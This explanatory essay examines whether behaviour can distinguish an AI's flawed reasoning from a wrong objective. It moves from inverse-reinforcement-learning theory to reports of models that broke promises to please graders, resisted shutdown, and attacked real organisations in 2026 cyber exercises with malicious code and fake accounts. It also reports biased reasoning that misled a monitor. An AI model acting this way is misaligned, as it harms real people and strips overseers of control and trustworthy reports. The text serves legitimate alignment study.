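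The split between bias and variance is more useful for choosing a repair than for identifying a system's goals. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer science questions 320 times each and averaged its answers in groups. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias did not change. In the three-option example, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.62 to 0.062 and leave the squared bias at 0.38, so error-incoherence would fall to 0.14. The most common answer would usually be correct. Asking the clinic's three systems ten times would not help, because they would recommend treatment every time. Averaging also works only when a system can try again from the same starting point, which an agent can't do once it has deleted another team's file.

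## Whether behaviour alone can separate bad reasoning from a wrong objective

Asking a system the same question many times shows how much its answers vary, but it doesn't explain a mistake the system makes every time. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a complete record of what an agent would do in every situation is compatible with every possible objective. The paper is about people, because some researchers hope that AI systems can learn what people want by watching what they do, but the proof applies equally to learned systems.

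### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann model an agent as two parts. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and a planner p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything that comes between what the agent wants and what it does, so it includes biases and false beliefs as well as good reasoning. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if

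p(R) = π

The observer knows the full policy π and how the environment responds to each action, and must infer the planner p and the reward function R from π. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes one step. Let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

Excluding planners that ignore their reward does not help, even if they hardly seem to be planners. Let q be a planner that outputs π when it receives R, and the best possible policy when it receives any other reward function. This planner is perfectly rational for every reward function except perhaps R, and it is still compatible with π. An observer can therefore always say that an agent has a given objective and is bad at pursuing it, however badly its behaviour seems to serve that objective.

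### Five explanations of one policy

Suppose the clinic uses a system only for patients who have tested positive, and the system recommends treatment every time. Its policy is "always treat". All of these pairs fit:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 for treating, 0 for not treating | Chooses the action with the highest reward |
| −1 for treating, 0 for not treating | Chooses the action with the lowest reward |
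| 0 for everything | Treats, whatever the reward |
| 4 for treating the sick, −1 for treating the healthy | Ignores prevalence, then maximises expected reward |
| 4 for treating the sick, −0.05 for treating the healthy | Uses Bayes' rule, then maximises expected reward |

The last two rows are the prevalence-blind and underpriced systems. (Dividing their rewards by 4 would bring them into the range from −1 to 1 without changing any choice.) The other rows are versions of three pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, which anyone can construct for any policy. The system in the second row is averse to treating people, but it is so irrational that it always does what it least wants. It therefore behaves exactly like the system in the first row, which likes treating people and is good at it.

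This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help an agent get what it wants. A policy's regret is the best total reward available minus the policy's expected total. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the helper chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because the best policy for a reward function is the worst for its negative. Any policy's regrets under the two therefore add up to the whole gap between best and worst, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. For example, suppose treating a patient is worth 1 and not treating −1, or the other way round, and the helper doesn't know which. Tossing a coin for each patient gives an average reward of 0, so its regret is 1 per patient in either case. Treating everyone has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 per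 patient in the second.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible pair

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something.

Take the simplest pair that fits a policy. A program that describes this pair needs only one more instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to produce the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the pair. A program for the policy, in turn, needs only a short addition to describe a degenerate pair, such as "follow this policy whatever the reward". Putting these steps together,

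K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + a little ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + a little more

So the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest. For example, a planner that always treats, regardless of the reward, takes one line of code, while a description of the prevalence-blind system has to include the test's accuracy, the value of each outcome and the faulty calculation.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish an objective from its opposite. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that produces, for any reward function, the policy p would produce for its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so if a sensible pair of planner and reward function is simple, the pair with the opposite objective is about as simple.

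Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible description of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and classify the effect as a mistake rather than a preference. A record of what people paid does not include that judgement. People disagree about such judgements, between and within cultures, and some change their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

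These claims about simplicity are less secure than the theorem. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and in a language that abbreviates the sensible pair to the single symbol "0", that pair would be the simplest. Switching between two languages changes every complexity by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. Armstrong and Mindermann also have no exact definition of a sensible pair, so they offer its high complexity as a conjecture supported by informal arguments.

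The conjecture seems less convincing for some machines than for people. A full table of a chess program's moves may be astronomically large, but the program can be described briefly by the rules of chess, a search procedure and a reward for winning. That sensible pairing of search procedure and reward could be about as simple as any other, so Occam's razor would not count against it. But Occam's razor would also not rule out a description in which the program has a reward for losing and searches for the move that scores worst by that reward.

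Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs still do well if the measure includes running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a combination that used one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement, because it would divide the complexity between planner and reward.

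### The older ambiguity in inferring rewards

Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer rewards from behaviour assumed to be optimal. Even when the planner is fixed by this assumption, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, and doubling all the rewards never changes which policy is best.

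An observer at the clinic might assume that the system reasons soundly and that curing a sick patient is worth 4. Because the system always treats, even at a 9.2% chance of disease, the observer can then infer that the penalty for treating a healthy patient is below about 0.40. The observer can narrow this down by watching the system in places where the disease is rarer. If it starts treating when the chance of disease passes 1.2%, the penalty must be 0.05.

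Watching the system in more places does not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. Imagine an exaggerating system that has the correct penalty of 1 but always takes the odds of disease to be 20 times what the evidence supports. At the clinic, the true odds after a positive test are about 1 to 10, and this system takes them to be about 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. It treats when

20 × odds × (4 ÷ 1) > 1

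The underpriced system gets the odds right but has a penalty of 0.05, so it treats when

odds × (4 ÷ 0.05) > 1

Both conditions simplify to 80 × odds > 1, so the system with the reasoning error and the system with the misspecified objective make the same choice for every patient at every prevalence. Neither is degenerate, and a developer could easily build either by accident. Varying the prevalence could identify the prevalence-blind system, which would ignore the change, but only because the clinic already had a short list of possible faults.

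This ambiguity is often harmless when the aim is prediction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), which compares methods from machine learning and economics for inferring rewards, describes a Google Maps project that learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved its route recommendations by 16–24%. A system like this can recommend good routes without determining whether drivers dislike hills or overestimate how much time hills add.

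The difference matters more when someone may correct a false belief. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of similar research on travel, warns that if a model leaves out something that affects people's choices, the reward it learns may partly reflect their beliefs or constraints. A driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed and a driver who dislikes bridges both avoid it, but only the first will start using it after learning it is open. Similarly, accurate odds would fix the exaggerating system but not the underpriced system, which already has them.

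### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

To infer rewards at all, researchers have to assume something about the planner, and no simple assumption is exactly true of people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong the assumption can be before the inferred reward has the wrong best policies. A researcher who assumes optimal behaviour has no guarantee if the agent departs from it at all. A common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational planner, which makes mistakes at random but makes costly ones less often:

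P(action) is proportional to exp(β × Q(action))

Here Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and then behaves optimally, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1 and two actions worth 2 and 1, the agent chooses the better one about 73% of the time. This assumption is much safer, because the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The clinic's prevalence-blind system fails that condition, because it treats every patient who tests positive there, even though treating is the worse action.

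Neither assumption is safe if the researcher is wrong about how the environment works or how much the agent discounts future rewards. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that even a tiny error about discounting can lead to a very different reward function. Suppose an agent values a reward one step away at 90% of its size, but a researcher assumes 91%. The researcher could fit the agent's behaviour with a reward function in which some detour gains 910 now and loses 1,000 one step later, because these cancel out at 91%. At the true 90%, the detour is worth 910 − 900 = 10. If the agent's real preferences concern rewards of about 1, that 10 would outweigh them, and a helper relying on the inferred reward function would send the agent on the detour.

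This is a worst case, and a method that avoided unnecessarily large rewards would probably not produce it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function is not excluded.

### Assuming competence and inferring beliefs

An observer can also assume that an agent reasons well towards a known objective and try to infer what it believes. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that this is possible for a certain class of agents that do well across many environments. These agents' choices reveal a model of what causes what.

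An observer who has seen an agent in only one environment can infer much less from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In ordinary use, A works for two patients in five and B for three in five, and the AI knows this. Its developers want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that agree about all the ordinary results. In one model, A would work for one in five of the new patients and B for four in five. In the other, A would work for four in five and B for two in five. The AI's past choices are consistent with either model, so an observer cannot tell from them which treatment it would choose for the new patients.

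That example assumes that the observer knows the AI's objective. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue a proxy, a measure related to the intended objective. Without some assumption about how closely the two are related, the AI's past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice in a new situation.

### Whether there is a fact to find

Some philosophers would reject the stranger pairs at once. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson argued that we can understand what other people say and think only by assuming they are mostly consistent and mostly right by our own standards. Daniel Dennett recommended the "intentional stance", which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicting it will act accordingly. Newell's principle of rationality works in much the same way. Bellot and colleagues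 illustrate Dennett's idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believes cold weather makes food scarce. This description may help us predict how bears will respond to a changing climate.

Interpretivist philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Attributing them already assumes a good deal of rationality, so a system can be irrational in some respects but not in all. On this view, an agent that always does what it least wants is impossible, because nothing would justify saying that it wanted the opposite of what it kept choosing. A planner that acts the same way whatever the reward has no goals, and so is not irrational either.

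Interpretivism does not settle whether a system gives side effects too little weight or relies on an exaggerated estimate, since each description attributes one fault to an otherwise sensible agent. An interpreter who is charitable about the system's reasoning will blame its objective, while one who expects a medical system to give side effects enough weight will blame its estimate. Davidson and Dennett both accepted that two interpretations can be equally good and that there may be no further fact about which is correct. If we knew only which treatments the system chose, there might be no answer to whether it was irrational.

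Realists about belief think the question has an answer, because a system's internal structure determines what it believes and wants. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. It could behave just like an intelligent person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence. A realist can similarly say that the exaggerating system is irrational, because it calculates a 67% chance of disease from evidence that supports 9.2%, and that the system with the wrong objective is not, even though both recommend the same treatments.

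Realists still have to say which internal states count as beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw on both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act to argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* says that a belief should be true where we would expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different topics, and guide what the system does. The requirements of truth and consistency bring back part of Davidson's assumption. If nearly all of a network's supposed beliefs were false and contradictory, a realist who accepted these conditions would have reason to doubt that they were beliefs, and so could not use them to show that the network reasons badly. Realists and interpretivists therefore disagree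 mostly about cases like the two clinic systems, in which different mechanisms produce the same choices.

### What could break the tie

To choose between those two systems, the clinic needs information other than more records of treatment. Both systems predict every choice equally well, so by Bayes' rule each new observation leaves the odds between them unchanged.

The clinic could make an assumption about the system. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. One natural assumption is that a system reports what it believes. If the clinic asks for the chance of disease, the system with the wrong objective should then answer 9.2%, and the one that overestimates the chance should answer 67%. But these answers are also behaviour, and a system might calculate 9.2% and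 report 67% because training rewarded alarming reports. The answers therefore distinguish the two faults only if the clinic has reason to think they are honest. The experiments researchers have run on language models all depend on such assumptions.

An observer could also learn the planner separately, by studying how the agent turns objectives into actions on tasks where its objective is known, then applying the result to other tasks. This assumes that the agent reasons the same way on both sets of tasks. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate report that researchers who tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps met significant practical difficulties. Another option is to assume that an agent's errors result from making the best use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann object that, for people,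 this would mean assuming that human goals roughly match evolution's.

Developers of learned systems can look up how training worked, which people who study humans cannot do. If the training code sets the penalty for treating healthy patients at 0.05, it becomes much more likely that the system treats them because its objective penalizes this too little. That is still not certain, since the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Developers can also observe a system while it is learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the reward of an agent that starts out making poor choices and improves. It proves that some methods work if the agent improves in specified ways, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

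The most direct way to tell bad reasoning from a wrong objective is to examine the program. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when that chance is high or when it is low.

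This works only if the parts of the program represent what they seem to represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a neural network has no labels. But if researchers can find the internal state that represents a belief, they can judge the agent's choices by that belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses agents against their own internal beliefs as well as against the truth.

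Researchers can also change a system's internal state and observe how it behaves. The new behaviour comes from an altered program, so it is not part of the policy that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows. Suppose the clinic finds the number that each system uses as the chance of disease and sets it to 5%. The system with the wrong objective would still treat, because its threshold is 1.2%. The system that overestimates the chance of disease would stop treating, because it has the correct threshold of 20%.

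## Experiments that test for mistaken beliefs and wrong objectives

A clinic that cannot look inside its systems can still tell some faults apart by experiment. It can change something the systems' beliefs ought to depend on, keep the rewards the same, and see which systems change their decisions.

Suppose the disease's prevalence falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the clinic's records show the change. A patient who tests positive now has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The underpriced system uses the new figure and stops treating, because the chance is below its 1.2% treatment threshold. The other two systems keep treating. The prevalence-blind system still takes the test's sensitivity as the chance of disease, and the transplanted system still assumes the 30% prevalence of its old hospital.

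In a second test, prevalence is back at 1% and the clinic gives each system that figure. The transplanted system recalculates the probability of disease as 9.2% and stops treating. The other two already had the correct prevalence, so their behavior does not change.

| System | Prevalence falls to 0.1% | Clinic states the true prevalence of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence-blind | Treats | Treats |
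| Underpriced | Stops | Treats |
| Transplanted | Treats | Stops |

Neither test distinguishes the underpriced system from the exaggerating one, which takes the odds of disease to be 20 times too high, because the two make the same choice at every prevalence. Adding a second treatment could distinguish them, because a mistaken belief affects every decision that relies on it, while a wrong penalty affects only the decisions to which it applies. Suppose the new treatment does 1 unit of good to the sick and 1 unit of harm to the healthy, so the right threshold is 50%, and the clinic gives both systems these correct values. The underpriced system computes a 9.2% chance of disease and withholds the new treatment, while the exaggerating system computes 67% and gives it.

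These experiments are harder to run on language models because nobody has a list of the models' possible faults, and one sentence in a prompt may change several beliefs at once. The model may also infer that the sentence is false or part of a test.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes a grader rewards, where a grader is any process that scores the model's output. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model acts like a model that does what they intend. The boat in CoastRunners was not reward-seeking in this sense, because it collected points without representing whatever awarded them.

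In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of model by changing the models' beliefs about the grader. They avoided simply stating the grader's wishes in the prompt because a capable model may suspect a trick. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

Instead, they trained the belief into the model. For each preference they wanted to teach, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as academic papers, news articles and company memos. The documents might describe a world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. None of the documents described how an AI system behaves, so the model under test had no behaviour to copy. The preferences concerned points of style with no right answer, so the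 model had little reason of its own to favour either side.

Teaching one belief at a time did not work. The researchers had built a model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support European law, and it adopted the style. A model that serves its users might likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader wants some feature f and the developer wants the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. Then

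grader gap = (rate of f in the first copy) − (rate of f in the second copy)

If the model always follows the grader, the first copy always produces f and the second never does, so the gap is 100 percentage points. If it always follows the developer, the gap is −100. If neither affects its output, the gap is about zero.

Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European regulation. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three points of style, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party opposed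 the grader. In pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap changed little, so reinforcement learning had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

The researchers then studied honesty instead of style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could not finish its task without that tool.

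| Checkpoint | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues report the gap in log odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. Measured in odds, the contrast is even sharper. The change of belief multiplied the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by about 2 and the late checkpoint's by about 68. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

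If the late checkpoint's objective was the grader's approval, then its objective was at fault rather than its reasoning. It used what it had learned about the grader to choose the action that the grader would reward. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, worked out that the grader would run tests on the code, and then made a promise that it planned to break. The experiment does not show whether approval was its final goal or a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both.

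### Does the training change only beliefs?

That diagnosis assumes, as Højmark and colleagues state, that training on the documents changes the beliefs the documents describe and does not otherwise change the model in ways that produce the gap. If the training also changed the model's aims, the gap would measure a change the researchers had introduced.

The documents clearly had some side effects. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after training on either set than before, probably because both sets discuss honesty so much. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's cancels only the effects that the two sets share. Documents about a grader that wants tasks finished by any means might still teach a model that cutting corners is normal, whoever is grading. But this explanation would also have to account for why the same documents affected the early checkpoint much less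 than a later version of the same model. The researchers considered several alternatives, including that later checkpoints absorb the documents better, and found none that explained the results.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose dispositions they knew. They trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. With the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on one question of style. On the other three tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that version rather than the method, since the original model already favoured the grader and training had moved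 it towards users. That is plausible, but it means a single gap is less reliable than a change in the gap.

A better check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained outside the project. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, and Redwood had independently judged that this model learned the cheating less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the cheating models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

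The main evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model family, and o3 is no longer a current model. Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the models before and after they read the documents, although that would be the obvious way to look for changes in aims. They expect the method to get harder to use, because more capable models may recognise planted beliefs.

### The dispute over shutdown

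In another dispute, researchers changed a model's instructions to find out why it disobeyed them. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave thirteen language models simple tasks and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. In more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the tasks. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when the prompt explicitly told them not to.

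These models may have acquired an objective of their own, such as staying switched on. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more ordinary explanation after reading the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's set-up. The prompt told the model to complete the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and the model seemed to treat the first instruction as more important. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting. The same clarification worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On this account, the models had a mistaken belief about what their users wanted most, and a clearer instruction corrected it, much as supplying the true prevalence corrects the transplanted system.

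Palisade replied that ambiguity could not fully explain the resistance, because some models continued to resist under clearer instructions. Models also obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input that developers write and that models are supposed to give more weight. If models were just unsure which instruction took priority, putting this one in the system prompt should have made them obey it more often. Models also resisted more when the wording suggested they would never run again. This could point to an aim of self-preservation, though a model trained on many stories about machines that resist shutdown might also be imitating those stories.

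Even for Gemini, the change of behaviour has two possible explanations. The forceful statement of priorities may have corrected a misunderstanding, or it may have outweighed a drive to finish that is still there. To tell them apart, an experimenter could keep the clarified wording and make the unfinished task increasingly important. A model that had only misunderstood would allow the shutdown every time, while one with a strong drive to finish should start to resist again at some point.

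### Anthropic's incidents and what the models believed

In the summer of 2026, the same question arose about events outside the laboratory. Several Claude models attacked real organisations during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic, which had commissioned the exercises from a partner, had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

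In its first report, in July, Anthropic put most of the blame on that false information. Claude had kept calling the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, so Anthropic inferred that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

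The new assessment relied on replays of three of the four incidents, which involved Claude Opus 4.7, an unnamed research model and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted a model from some point in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and counted how often it continued.

| Model | Change to the record | Result of the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real company's site in 69% |
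| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company is real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note that access is prohibited | 0% |
| Research model | None | Backed off in 5.5% |
| Research model | Company details made to look fake | Backed off in 0% |
| Research model | Model's own reasoning made to state that the target is real | Backed off in 100% |
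| Mythos 5 | None | Went ahead in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet is real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Outright statement that the host is on the public internet | 0% by its original route |

Opus 4.7 comes closest to the clinic's transplanted system. Its fictional target shared a name with a real company, and Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real. It wrongly believed that it had permission, and its behaviour changed when the evidence about permission changed. But the mistake was not innocent, because the model could have corrected it by asking itself who had given permission. It questioned its authorisation in only 1.5% of replays, yet when researchers asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

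The research model's behaviour also depended on what it believed, but it handled its evidence badly. After its practice target went offline, it ran experiments to test whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. Separate copies of the model, shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, took 66% of them to indicate a real system, compared with 31% in the original run. The model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but the replays suggest that this was lucky and that it would usually have carried on.

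The model was also not trying to get the data at any cost. When researchers added an instruction that let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every replay from the point where the target went offline. Anthropic thinks that a drive to complete the task, combined with no way to stop, pushed the model towards the belief that let it continue.

### Mythos 5 and the weight of evidence

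The Mythos 5 incident worried Anthropic most. The model published a malicious software package on the real internet, and 15 outside systems installed it. When copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence separately, they judged that 79% of the pieces indicated a real system. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion in about 1% of its actions. This comparison separates competence from performance, and it suggests that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence but usually did not do so while it was working.

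The comparison exaggerates the fault somewhat, because the separate copies had not seen the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement is evidence for a simulation, so a sound reasoner who had read it would also be slower to call things real. But its effect should weaken as evidence for the real internet accumulates. Suppose a reasoner starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation and then sees four independent signs, each four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds become 256 to 99 in favour of the real internet, a probability of about 72%.

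Mythos 5 changed in the opposite direction. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. About 200 actions later, it said so in about 15%, although the evidence that the internet was real had been growing.

The replays are harder to interpret. Hints of realism made Mythos 5 far more likely to write that its target might be real, but no less likely to go ahead. Only an outright statement that the target was real stopped it, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays. A system that gives too little weight to harming strangers would behave like this, because it would continue until the harm was almost certain. A system that wrote down its doubts but kept acting on the assumption that everything was simulated would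 behave the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity, which here applies to a real attack.

Asking the model did not settle the matter, because its answers depended on who would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers under normal conditions and in 27% when the question was described as private. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% when challenged, though it had seen no new evidence.

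Researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. A fixed belief or a fixed objective doesn't explain this drop very well, because the model's beliefs about the rules and its regard for them should not change that much in three turns. The model seems to have kept going because of its own recent activity.

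Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved both biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify what one is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue a task even when it could cause harm. Biased reasoning is a failure of theoretical rationality, while recklessness looks more like the result of an incomplete objective. The two may be connected, since an objective that puts too much weight on finishing a task could bias a model's reasoning toward the conclusion that nobody will get hurt.

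The company did not find a single cause in training. Many training environments are simulations, so its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would be another version of the transplanted system's fault, but it cannot explain why copies with the same training read the evidence correctly in isolation. More training on tasks where the right response is to accept failure reduced biased reasoning. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

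Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, another language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning in which Mythos 5 described everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed.

### AISI's incident and the gap between answers and actions

The UK's AISI had its own incident in July 2026, while testing models that it had deliberately given open internet access, with some safety filters off. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created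 fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In its August technical report, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to find out by replaying the incident in a simulator. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 had before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

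The researchers then had one copy of the model continue the task from each edited summary, and asked another copy whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the copies that continued the task attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", 3 of 25 copies still attacked.

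This seems to conflict with Anthropic's replays, in which one plain statement was enough to stop Mythos 5 from following its original route. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just read, while AISI's edits were in a long summary that also contained the model's plan and some contradictory remarks. A contradictory summary justifies some doubt, but not acting as if that doubt had been settled in favour of attacking.

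If the answers show what Mythos 5 believed, then it had the information but did not act on it. That would be a fault in its objective, or a failure to act on its own judgement. But the answers came from a different copy of the model than the one that attacked, and a direct question about harm may prompt a model to consider evidence that it never considers in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long and difficult work, though they lack the information about training needed to check this.

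Järviniemi and colleagues also found clear reasoning errors. Mythos 5 noticed that the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the exercise's designers. Human programmers who use AI assistants have such files too, so the file was not evidence that the maintainer was an AI or that the designers had planted it. They listed 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the count, including less capable ones from the same company.

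The researchers describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks. The best evidence for this is that the errors all went in one direction. If the models had only lacked ability, they should also have made some bad arguments that the maintainer was real, and the researchers saw none. However, the evidence about the motive is indirect and comes from what the models wrote.

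### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

Six of the seven models in AISI's replays, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they stated that an attack would cause harm. AISI also built 100 new simulated exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none.

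When Opus 5 and most of the other newer models held back, they mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but this evidence suggests it held back more because of the difficulty than because of its objective. Like the CoastRunners agent with poor timing, it might behave worse if it became more capable.

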